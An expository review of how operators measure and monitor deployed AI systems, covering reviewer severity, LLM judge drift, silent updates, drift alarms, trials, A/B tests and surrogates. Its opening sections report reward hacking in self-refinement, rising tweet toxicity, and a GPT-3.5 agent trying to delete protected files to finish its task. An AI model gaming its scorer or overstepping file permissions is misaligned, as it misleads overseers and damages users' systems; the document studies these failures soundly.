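Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays, five times each. A second copy of the model scored every draft from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Human readers with a background in the humanities scored the drafts by the same criteria, but saw each one by itself. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only area where both scores kept rising.

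When another copy of GPT-3.5 read each draft without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the problem wasn't simply that GPT-3.5 judges essays badly. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model with the same history make the same mistakes about what the criteria mean. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and the human scores for its later drafts went up. As an inexpensive precaution, an operator can have a fresh copy of the judge score the final draft.

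Other side effects involve something the score doesn't measure. In 2024, a different team, led by Alexander Pan, had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets to make them more engaging, as judged by simulated readers. The tweets became more toxic. The team also found that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task, as Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *LCO*.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment and tested a way to prevent the harm. Their method, LCO, first has the model list three to five safety rules for the task. The model then writes several candidates, combines the best ones and alters the worst, and GPT-4o picks one that is safe and effective. If every candidate breaks the rules, the system stops. The table shows how often toxicity tended to rise from draft to draft. If toxicity changed at random, the figure would be about half.

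| Model | No protection | Prompt that puts safety first | LCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 42.1% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 35.0% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 70.0% | 52.6% |

LCO clearly helped GPT-4 and Llama, but a simple prompt did better on the other two models. Some of the improvement follows directly from the method, because LCO uses a toxicity score to choose among the candidates. An operator would still have to think of toxicity beforehand, which is hard when a side effect is unexpected.

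Wan and colleagues also tested agents that use simulated tools, where the risks include leaking private data and losing money. LCO cut GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22.2% to 7.0% in the main results, though a second table lists the lower figure as 0.7%. A typical LCO setting needed about 24 model calls per task instead of 5 and took 9.3 seconds instead of 2.6. All the models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current ones.

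One of their results suggests that obstacles can provoke unsafe behaviour. The unprotected GPT-3.5 agent behaved unsafely in 10% of runs when no tool failed, 32% with up to two failures per run, and 8% with up to three. The rate may have dropped at up to three failures because the agent gave up before doing anything unsafe.

A habit that builds up within conversations can also carry over into the next version of a model. In an experiment on Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis couldn't earn a higher reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the training prompts contained earlier turns full of emojis and the chatbot imitated them. The team now cleans up both the reward and the conversations it uses as prompts.

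## How can an operator tell a changed system from a changed measurement?

A system's score can fall even if the system hasn't changed, because a stricter reviewer has joined, the cases have become harder, or somebody has updated the model that does the scoring. An operator who sees the score fall usually wants to know what to repair, but repairing the system won't help with any of these.

### Defining failure first

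Engineers usually call a machine reliable if it delivers the required performance for a stated period under stated conditions. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, note that definitions of reliability vary between industries, but that AI differs more in what counts as "performance". Laws, standards and customers define the required performance for most technical equipment, while AI developers often rely on a set of benchmark tasks.

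Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its source documents change. Their own broad definition of failure includes a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, but counts admitting that the evidence is insufficient as a success. Under a narrower definition, the same chatbot could have a very different failure rate.

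Event counts also need to be divided by the amount of use, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads. The companies ranked differently by total count than by count per mile. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model of chance predicts. After a correction for this extra variation, the fall could not be distinguished from no change.

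### An AI interviewer and its reviewers

The recruitment firm micro1 uses a voice-and-video agent called Zara to interview tens of thousands of job applicants a week. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines how the firm evaluated Zara. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks, and scored each interview on nine groups of checks, such as latency, freezes and conversation structure. The study reports the average of the nine scores as an index, in standard deviations (SD). The researchers also had a log of changes to the agent's code and, from May, daily counts of support tickets.

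Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch.

The study treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = agent's reliability + reviewer's severity + noise

Nobody can observe the first part directly. The second is negative for a strict reviewer, and the average for a batch includes the severity of whoever scored it. Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 SD lower than reviewer A. In the batch of August 10, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the batch average by

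0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD

The agent improved by an estimated 0.48 SD between May 9, before B joined, and August 10, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

Over the whole period, the raw index rose by only 0.002 SD a month. After correction for the reviewers, it rose by 0.102 SD a month, and the smoothed estimate was 0.53 SD higher in the last complete batch than in the first. A manager who looked only at raw averages would have thought that five months of engineering had achieved nothing.

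### Why overlapping reviewers allow the correction

Two reviewers of the same batch are judging the same agent, so its reliability cancels out when we subtract one average from the other:

A's average − B's average = A's severity − B's severity

When one reviewer scores two batches, the severity cancels out instead:

A's later average − A's earlier average = change in reliability

The firm can also compare reviewers who never share a batch, as long as other reviewers link them. If A and B score the same batch, and B and C later do the same, the firm can put C's scores on A's scale. But if A had left the day before B started, the firm couldn't have told from the scores whether a lower average meant a worse agent or a stricter reviewer.

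The correction assumes that the firm doesn't give one reviewer the harder recordings, and that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The second assumption is only roughly true here. B was stricter in all nine batches that A and B shared, but the gap between their scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD, which is more variation than chance would explain. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose by 0.124 SD a month. These checks are reassuring, but they couldn't detect both reviewers becoming more lenient together.

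A single correction for each reviewer isn't enough. Reviewer B was 1.40 SD stricter than Reviewer A on latency, where a reviewer has to judge how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 SD stricter on conversation structure. B was also more lenient than A about critical failures, such as lost data or badly out-of-sync video.

The measured change also depends on what counts as a failure. After a large update in April, the index rose by 0.20 SD, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. The smoothed rate peaked at 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% by August. Some of these failures may have been in the recordings rather than the interviews, because a candidate who reconnected could start a second recording that overwrote the first.

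The checks also missed a problem in a test version of the agent. One reviewer's overall impression of it fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the scores on the nine groups barely changed.

Finally, the correction can't separate changes in the agent from changes in the applicants. Interviews for software jobs rose from 17% of the total in March to 27% in May, and starting in June, fewer applicants came through referrals. Zhang and Esposito think these shifts probably don't explain the whole improvement, because the scores improved mainly in areas the engineers had worked on.

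### How long an evaluation stays useful

Even a perfect correction describes the agent only at the time of the evaluation. Let P be the variance of the operator's uncertainty just after an evaluation, and suppose that random changes add variance q every week. After s weeks, the variance is P + qs. The study treats an evaluation as stale once the standard deviation of this uncertainty reaches D, the size of a change that the operator cares about. Setting P + qs equal to D² gives

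s = (D² − P) / q

As an illustration with invented values, let D = 0.5, P = 0.03 and q = 0.044 per week:

s = (0.25 − 0.03) / 0.044 = 5 weeks

This standard is lenient because, if the uncertainty is normally distributed, there is by then about a one-in-three chance that the agent's reliability differs from the last estimate by more than D. To keep that chance below 5%, an operator would have to divide D by 1.96, and the same evaluation would be stale in less than six days.

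For the interviewer, Zhang and Esposito set D to 0.20 SD, the largest change they saw around an update, and also got about five weeks. With only 14 batches, this estimate is very rough, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks.

The formula also assumes gradual drift, but the index moved in a few jumps. The largest, 0.34 SD, came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged update. Apart from that jump and the updates, the scores are consistent with an agent that didn't change. An evaluation might therefore stay accurate for months and then become outdated in a day.

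### How often to evaluate

Frequent evaluations are expensive, but infrequent ones leave the operator acting on old information. Let c be the cost of evaluating one batch, h the number of weeks between batches, and κ the weekly cost of each unit of variance in the operator's uncertainty. If the batches are large enough for sampling error to be small, the weekly cost that depends on h is

c/h + κqh/2

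The first term falls as h grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest at

h* = √(2c / (κq))

Suppose a batch costs $4,400, κ is $50,000 and q is again 0.044. The best interval is then √(8,800 / 2,200) = 2 weeks. The operator spends $2,200 a week on evaluation and loses another $2,200 a week by acting on outdated estimates. The best interval would double to four weeks if evaluations cost four times as much, and halve to one week if reliability drifted four times as fast. Zhang and Esposito didn't have figures for c and κ, so they couldn't say whether two weeks was right for micro1.

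They also prove that an evaluation has no value if it can't affect what the firm repairs. At micro1, evaluation results arrived every two weeks, but the firm updated the production agent only three times in five months. Faster repairs might have helped more than additional evaluations, although the firm may have had good reasons to bundle its changes.

### Complaints as a second opinion

Support tickets gave the researchers a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. The number of tickets about interviews was roughly flat or slightly rising, while the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical issues grew faster. Interview tickets therefore fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets, and by about 7% a month per interview.

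This agrees with the corrected index, but complaints also depend on who bothers to complain:

complaints = interviews × failure rate × share of affected people who complain

Suppose 5% of 1,000 interviews fail and 20% of the affected applicants complain. The operator then receives 10 complaints. If the failure rate rises to 6% but only 15% of those affected complain, the number of complaints falls to 9. Zhang and Esposito suspect the opposite bias at micro1, because applicants without a contact at the firm may complain more readily, and their share was growing. The problem may be severe in medicine. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that reports of harm are probably not enough to monitor an AI system that reads X-rays without a radiologist, because people report so few problems with medical devices.

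The study can't show that evaluation caused the improvement. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so the study has no period or group without evaluation to compare against. No entry in the change log cites an evaluation result. About 63% of code changes came within a week after results were typically ready, compared with 67% expected by chance, but this test was too weak to rule out an effect. The index and the tickets could also have improved for some unrelated reason.

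### When the rater is a model

Many operators use a language model as a judge because it is much cheaper than a person. These judges also differ in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An operator can't detect such a difference from correlation, because correlation stays the same when a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

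The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models, and how severely the models graded changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its pupils' scores fall sharply, even if the pupils wrote just as well.

Each version of a judge is in effect a new rater, so an operator should again have both versions score the same items. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100. The operator should also keep the old scores, because a vendor may withdraw the old version before the comparison, as happened with one judge during the study.

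Severity is a systematic error, so averaging several scores from one judge doesn't remove it. Calibration against human scores helps, but not enough to rely on a model for pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a more general statistical model, which separates a rater's severity from the difficulty of each question.

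Human raters can also change because of the AI they are rating. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject AI readings of chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The vendors didn't update the AI tools during the study, so the rise probably came from the clinicians, who may have begun to trust the tools too much. An operator who used agreement as an outcome measure would have recorded an improvement. The study was a simulation on old X-rays, and some of its authors work for the company behind the monitoring platform.

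### Different models under the same name

Companies often use a vendor's model over the internet by calling a fixed name, but the model behind that name can change. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that the vendor doesn't publicly link to a named version and date. A new safety filter would count, even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

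Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect such changes by repeatedly sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method tests whether the averages from two periods differ by more than chance would produce. It can detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year.

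The researchers watched 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The method only works on services that reveal these probabilities, and only 23% of the services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did. It also can't tell whether a model got better or worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends separate tests for each area of risk, because these can reveal problems that an overall score hides. An operator could use the cheap check to decide when to run these more expensive tests.

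Zhang and Esposito couldn't tell whether the interviewer's jump in late May came from a silent update, a setting that the change log didn't cover, or a different mix of applicants.

### What drift alarms can detect

Operators can't have people review every change, so many use automatic alarms for drift. The alarms differ mainly in what they watch.

| What the alarm watches | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
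|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New kinds of cases, broken sensors or data feeds | Misses a change in how the same inputs relate to outcomes; harmless changes can set it off |
| Outputs | A shift in the model's scores or in how many cases it flags | Misses new errors that leave the overall mix of outputs the same |
| Outcomes | More errors, whatever the cause | Often comes late; can confuse a worse model with a rarer outcome or new recording habits |

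An outcome alarm can also go off because the system is working, as with the preventive heart drug that lowered a useful model's AUC.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested input and output alarms on 1.37 million loans. In one experiment, he reversed the recorded outcome of up to 25% of the loans, so that some defaults became repayments and vice versa. The alarms' readings didn't change, because the alarms never use outcomes. A lender that relied on them would have missed a serious problem. On the original data, the alarms for a model fitted to 2008 loans and never updated stayed at the highest level every year from 2011 to 2018, so they could no longer warn of anything new.

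Small samples cause false alarms as well. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. One of the alarms used the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking. PSI sorts cases into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

(share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

With 50 cases a day, the PSI alarm went off on all 30 days. With 200 cases, it went off on fewer than two, and with 300 or more it almost never went off. Random variation explains much of this difference. For ten bins and a large reference sample, it alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 with 50 cases, just below the usual threshold of 0.2, but only 0.045 with 200 cases.

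The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, did best overall. It rarely gave false alarms, and it detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. An alarm called MMD also rarely gave false alarms, but it almost never detected the drift that Singh added. The experiment used one dataset and changed only people's ages, so the ranking may not hold for other datasets or inputs.

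Outcome alarms avoid the blind spot of the other two kinds but may come too late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and alarms that didn't use outcomes gave no reliable signal. An outcome alarm went off soon after the decline began if outcomes were available immediately, but didn't go off before the simulation ended if they took a year to arrive. To get outcomes sooner, an operator can have people label a few cases and a model label the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that this can trigger the alarm earlier while limiting false alarms. However, the labelling model is then a rater too, and a new version of it could shift the results.

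In practice, an alarm based on outcomes can be hard to interpret even with millions of cases. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to flag the 10% of its patients most likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that 18.3% of the patients flagged in 2016 had one of these outcomes, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. The share of all patients classified correctly stayed at about 90%, so an operator who watched only that figure would have missed this decline.

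Their figures suggest that the score itself had hardly got worse. It still caught about 48% of the patients who entered hospital or died, but the share of all patients who did so had fallen from 3.8% to 3.0%. If we keep the 2016 detection rate and change only how common the outcome was, the expected share among flagged patients is

0.484 × 2.97% / 9.99% ≈ 14.4%

The 9.99% is the share of patients flagged, so nearly all of the drop came from the outcome becoming rarer. That fits with the fact that removing the inputs that had changed most didn't reduce the drift. Most of the decline came around the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. If veterans were avoiding hospitals then, a lower admission rate wouldn't mean they were healthier, because admissions no longer measured their health in the same way.

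*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on drift alarms covers whether something changed but not what the operator should do next, and often assumes the operator should retrain. Retraining can do damage, however. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested models that start learning from scratch after each alarm. More false alarms went with significantly more errors in 26 combinations of model and alarm, and with significantly fewer in only two. Retraining is also the wrong response to a stricter reviewer, because the old model may have been fine and the new one would learn that reviewer's standards.

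## Which designs reveal or correct a harmful loop?

To find out whether a feedback loop is doing harm, an operator needs to compare people, places or periods that the system affected differently. An alarm can show that the system's figures have changed, but not what would have happened without the system. A penalty on predictions can stop a retraining loop from growing out of control, but it doesn't show whether the loop was doing harm.

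### A trial that counts deaths

A model's AUC can rise while patients do worse. A randomised trial can reveal this because it compares patients' outcomes with and without the model. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of a model that analyses electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The trial covered 15,965 patients and 39 physicians. Physicians received an AI report for patients in the intervention group, with a warning if the predicted risk of death was above the 95th percentile.

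Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The alert probably caused the difference, because it came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs, who also got more intensive care than similar patients in the control group. But the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, which compares the two death rates, ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be tiny. The researchers don't know exactly how the alert prevented deaths, and several of them could profit from the algorithm.

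Trials like this have to be large, because with a quarter as many patients, the typical chance error in the difference would have been about 0.6 percentage points, almost as big as the effect.

Randomised trials can also give disappointing results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* describes a randomised trial of an AI alert for hearts that pump weakly. The death rate was 4.3% with the alert and 4.5% without it, a difference well within chance. Physicians ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in both groups, so the alert seems to have had little influence on what they did.

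*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the Taiwanese trial randomised individual patients. One physician could therefore treat patients from both groups. If the alerts taught physicians to recognise dangerous ECGs, the control patients would have benefited too, and the trial would understate the alerts' effect. If flagged patients took intensive-care beds that control patients needed, the trial would overstate the effect. Randomising whole groups of clinicians reduces both problems, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such trials are slow and expensive.

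### When nobody wants to be in the control group

A trial also needs people who are willing to work without the system. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had trouble finding such people when it measured how AI tools affect programming speed. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Those tasks took 19% longer than the ones done without AI.

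METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. AI now appeared to reduce the time by 18% for developers who had also been in the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero, but METR distrusted the figures mainly because developers were avoiding work without AI. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

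Suppose a developer has 80 tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.75 hours with it, and 20 tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI would cut the total from 800 hours to 420, a saving of 48%. If the developer submits only the first 80 tasks to the experiment, the measured saving is 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't say by how much. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Paying more for a shorter experiment might help, as might giving everyone fixed tasks. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

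AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the problem is presumably worse now. Hospitals could face the same problem once staff rely on an alert, which is a good reason to run the trial before everyone has the tool.

### A/B tests whose arms teach each other

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more randomised experiments a year, which typically last three days to three months.

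When an A/B test compares two recommenders, both usually learn from the same pool of data. Suppose 10% of viewers would click on video A and 20% on video B. A "greedy" recommender always shows the video with the best record so far. B's first few viewers happened not to click, so this recommender would keep showing A if it learned only from its own data. An exploring recommender picks a video at random for 10% of displays and otherwise shows B, which it has found to be better.

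| | Greedy recommender | Exploring recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate when running alone | 10% | 19.5% |
| Click rate in an A/B test with shared data | 20% | 19.5% |

In the test, the greedy recommender learns that B is better from data the other recommender collects by showing people random videos. The greedy one does well without showing any random videos itself, so the company would pick it and would then lose the exploration data that its result depended on.

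Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal happens for a broad class of algorithms when the worse one explores too little. If it explores too much, the test still picks the better algorithm. They also suggest a simple check during rollout, when companies usually give the winning algorithm more users in stages. If the site's overall performance falls as that algorithm's share grows, the test probably picked the wrong one.

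*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence of data leaking between the arms of an experiment on a real platform. The experiment promoted recent content on a large recommender in a quarter of countries. Consumption of recent content also rose in control countries, especially those whose users liked the same things as users in the treated countries. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the control algorithm was learning from the treated users.

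Brennan and colleagues compare three ways to keep the arms apart, and Li and colleagues discuss a fourth, the switchback.

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Less data, which may hurt one algorithm more than the other |
| Clusters | Everyone in a group, such as a country, gets the same algorithm | Less precise, and similar groups still influence each other |
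| Split users and items | Each group of users can see only its own share of the items | Less data and fewer items to recommend |
| Switchback | Everyone gets one algorithm, then the other | The first algorithm may still affect behaviour in the second period |

In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, splitting both users and items removed the most bias, and clustering removed the least. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes continuing to share the data but giving less weight to examples that an algorithm's own arm would rarely have produced. This requires a good estimate of how likely each arm was to produce each example.

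### Paying for exploration

Exploration can correct a loop as well as reveal one, because it gathers data on options the system would otherwise not try. But ordinary A/B tests tend to make it look useless or harmful. On a video platform, for example, users in the exploring arm put up with some unfamiliar videos, while any hits they discover become available to both arms.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this problem on a Google short-video platform by giving each arm of the experiment its own users and its own videos. One arm reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it lost this help and competed normally. Over three months, this arm had about 50% more videos that went on to reach 10,000 further positive reactions. The increase was about the same for videos that reached 10 million,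 so the gain wasn't limited to minor successes.

To test whether users benefit from more such videos, the researchers hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the gap grew over time. This supports exploration, but the experiment measured the harm from removing videos, and adding the same number might help less. Satisfaction was also a proxy, predicted from survey data.

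*Online Matching* (2023) reports that exploring a large pool of new videos reduced overall user engagement by only 0.05%. Exploration in medicine or lending can do far more harm, since a random decision may deny someone treatment or give them a debt they can't repay.

### Reweighting the logs

If a site randomises some of its choices and records the probabilities, engineers can use its logs to estimate how a different policy would have done. The usual method is inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to results from choices that the site rarely made. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the formula, which for clicks is

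estimate = (1/N) × sum of (new probability / old probability) × click

N is the number of displays. The two probabilities are the new and old policies' chances of showing the item the viewer saw, and "click" is 1 if the viewer clicked and 0 if not.

Suppose a site shows item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 displays, A gets 900 and 90 clicks, while B gets 100 and 20 clicks. The raw counts favour A, but the weighted estimates favour B:

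Always show A: (1/1000) × 90 × (1/0.9) = 0.10

Always show B: (1/1000) × 20 × (1/0.1) = 0.20

In this simple case, dividing clicks by displays gives the same answers. The weights matter when the probabilities depend on the viewer, as they do on any personalised site:

| Viewers | Item | Probability | Displays | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 keen | A | 0.9 | 450 | 90 |
| 500 keen | B | 0.1 | 50 | 15 |
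| 500 casual | A | 0.1 | 50 | 2 |
| 500 casual | B | 0.9 | 450 | 45 |

A's click rate is 18.4% and B's is 12%, although both kinds of viewer prefer B. A looks better only because the site mostly showed it to keen viewers, who click more on everything. Weighting corrects this:

Always show A: (90/0.9 + 2/0.1) / 1000 = 0.12

Always show B: (15/0.1 + 45/0.9) / 1000 = 0.20

The method is noisy when the old probabilities are small. In the first example, each click on B counts ten times, so the estimate for B has a standard error of about 0.044, compared with 0.010 for A. Spreading displays evenly over all items is inefficient, because most displays go to items that no sensible policy would choose. In a simulation with 10,000 items, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 displays of ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 displays spread over all of them. The risk is that a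 new policy may choose items outside those ten.

The method fails completely for items that the site never showed. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that it in effect counts these items as worth zero, and that large industrial systems often choose without any randomness. For ranked lists, they propose using the chance that a user clicks on each item instead of the chance that the site shows it. This helps with items that users had some chance of clicking on, but not with items that never appeared.

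Even with perfect weights, the formula can't reveal a loop that changes people, because it treats each display as a separate event and estimates how today's viewers would react to B. For the video site in the first section, where cheaper videos gradually shortened viewers' attention spans, the formula would have been wrong in the same way as the model fitted to old logs.

### Patients without a score

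In medicine, a holdout is a random group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's score. These patients can still get any treatment. Because the score didn't influence their care, engineers can retrain the model on their records without training it on its own effects.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large such a group should be. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Too small a holdout makes the next model inaccurate for everyone, while too large a holdout leaves too many women without the score. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated the best size at 10,271, or about 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313, but the expected number of cases was almost the same.

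Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' figures imply that a holdout of 10,271 women, whose care would not use the risk score, would lead to roughly 15 to 35 extra cases of pre-eclampsia, out of about 8,200. They argue that having no holdout can be less ethical than having one, because the score then becomes less accurate for the whole population. That seems right if risks are changing and the score strongly affects treatment. If neither is true, withholding a useful score is hard to justify.

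*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that a random holdout also works like a clinical trial, since a hospital can compare outcomes with and without the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) recommends holdouts for monitoring as well as retraining. But a holdout large enough for retraining may be too small for comparing outcomes. In the pre-eclampsia example, the score would lower the rate of cases by about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, and the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.14 points, so the hospital could easily miss the benefit.

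### Predicting next year from this week

Platform operators care about whether people will still use the platform in six months, but few experiments last that long. Operators therefore use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the later outcome. A surrogate can be as simple as first-week use or can be a prediction from many early measures.

For a surrogate to be valid, the change under test must affect the later outcome only through the surrogate. If S is first-week use, Y is use after six months and T is the version a person gets, this requires

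E[Y | S, T] = E[Y | S]

First-week use is a valid surrogate for use after six months only if two groups with the same first-week use have the same expected use after six months, whichever version of the site they got. Suppose people who use a site for 10 hours in the first week usually use it for 8 hours a week six months later. Clickbait raises first-week use to 11 hours, so the old pattern predicts 8.8 hours a week six months later. But users feel cheated, and their use falls to 7 hours. The surrogate wrongly predicts an increase because clickbait also affects trust, which first-week use doesn't measure.

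The relationship between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the new experiment as in the older data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that this assumption may have to hold across very different datasets. A permanent change to a site adds another difficulty because it keeps affecting people after the early measurements end.

Simple surrogates do fairly well in practice. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with results after 63 days at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but most of the changes had no significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would usually have been right too. For every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, the forecasts picked out 65, along with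 about 17 others that the longer test wouldn't have supported.

None of those 17 would have been significantly harmful, though, and shorter tests let a company try more ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the missed successes, but could in principle run four times as many.

According to Sigerson and colleagues, the workshop's experts broadly agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from users, and pricing.

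| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time on the site | More time after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

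These are the changes to worry about if a feedback loop favours content that people click on but don't value, so a low average rate of reversals is weak reassurance. The Netflix study would have missed both Facebook reversals if those took more than 63 days to appear. Companies also tend to stop testing changes that look bad early, so they rarely learn which ones would have turned out well.

Even a long-term outcome can be the wrong thing to measure. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that YouTube began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks in 2012. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back, which was good for YouTube but not necessarily for its users.

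Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. They also warn that teams may game a surrogate. For example, if activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification that day, but there is no longer much reason to expect activity on day 60 to rise too.

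### Does adding measures remove the problem?

A team can watch several measures at once and use some of them as guardrails. A guardrail metric is one that the team doesn't try to raise, but that blocks a launch if it falls too far. For example, Su and colleagues tried to increase the number of videos that found an audience while keeping the user experience roughly unchanged. A guardrail that blocked launches when helpfulness fell by more than 5% would have stopped the more aggressive version of Meta's heart-trained chatbot.

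Adding measures helps less when their errors are correlated. In the earlier model, a score is the true value plus an error of equal variance, so half of any gain from selecting high scorers is real. Averaging ten such measures raises the real share to 91% if their errors are independent, but only to 55% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8. Clicks, watch time and return visits probably share many errors, since all three rise when a product is hard to stop using. A survey or an expert review is more likely to add new information.

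Using the extra measures as targets weakens them. If a guardrail test wrongly passes a harmful version 5% of the time, a team that keeps submitting new harmful versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through in 20 independent attempts. Adding more guardrails, however, causes more false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of harmless launches would set off at least one, and managers would soon start making exceptions.

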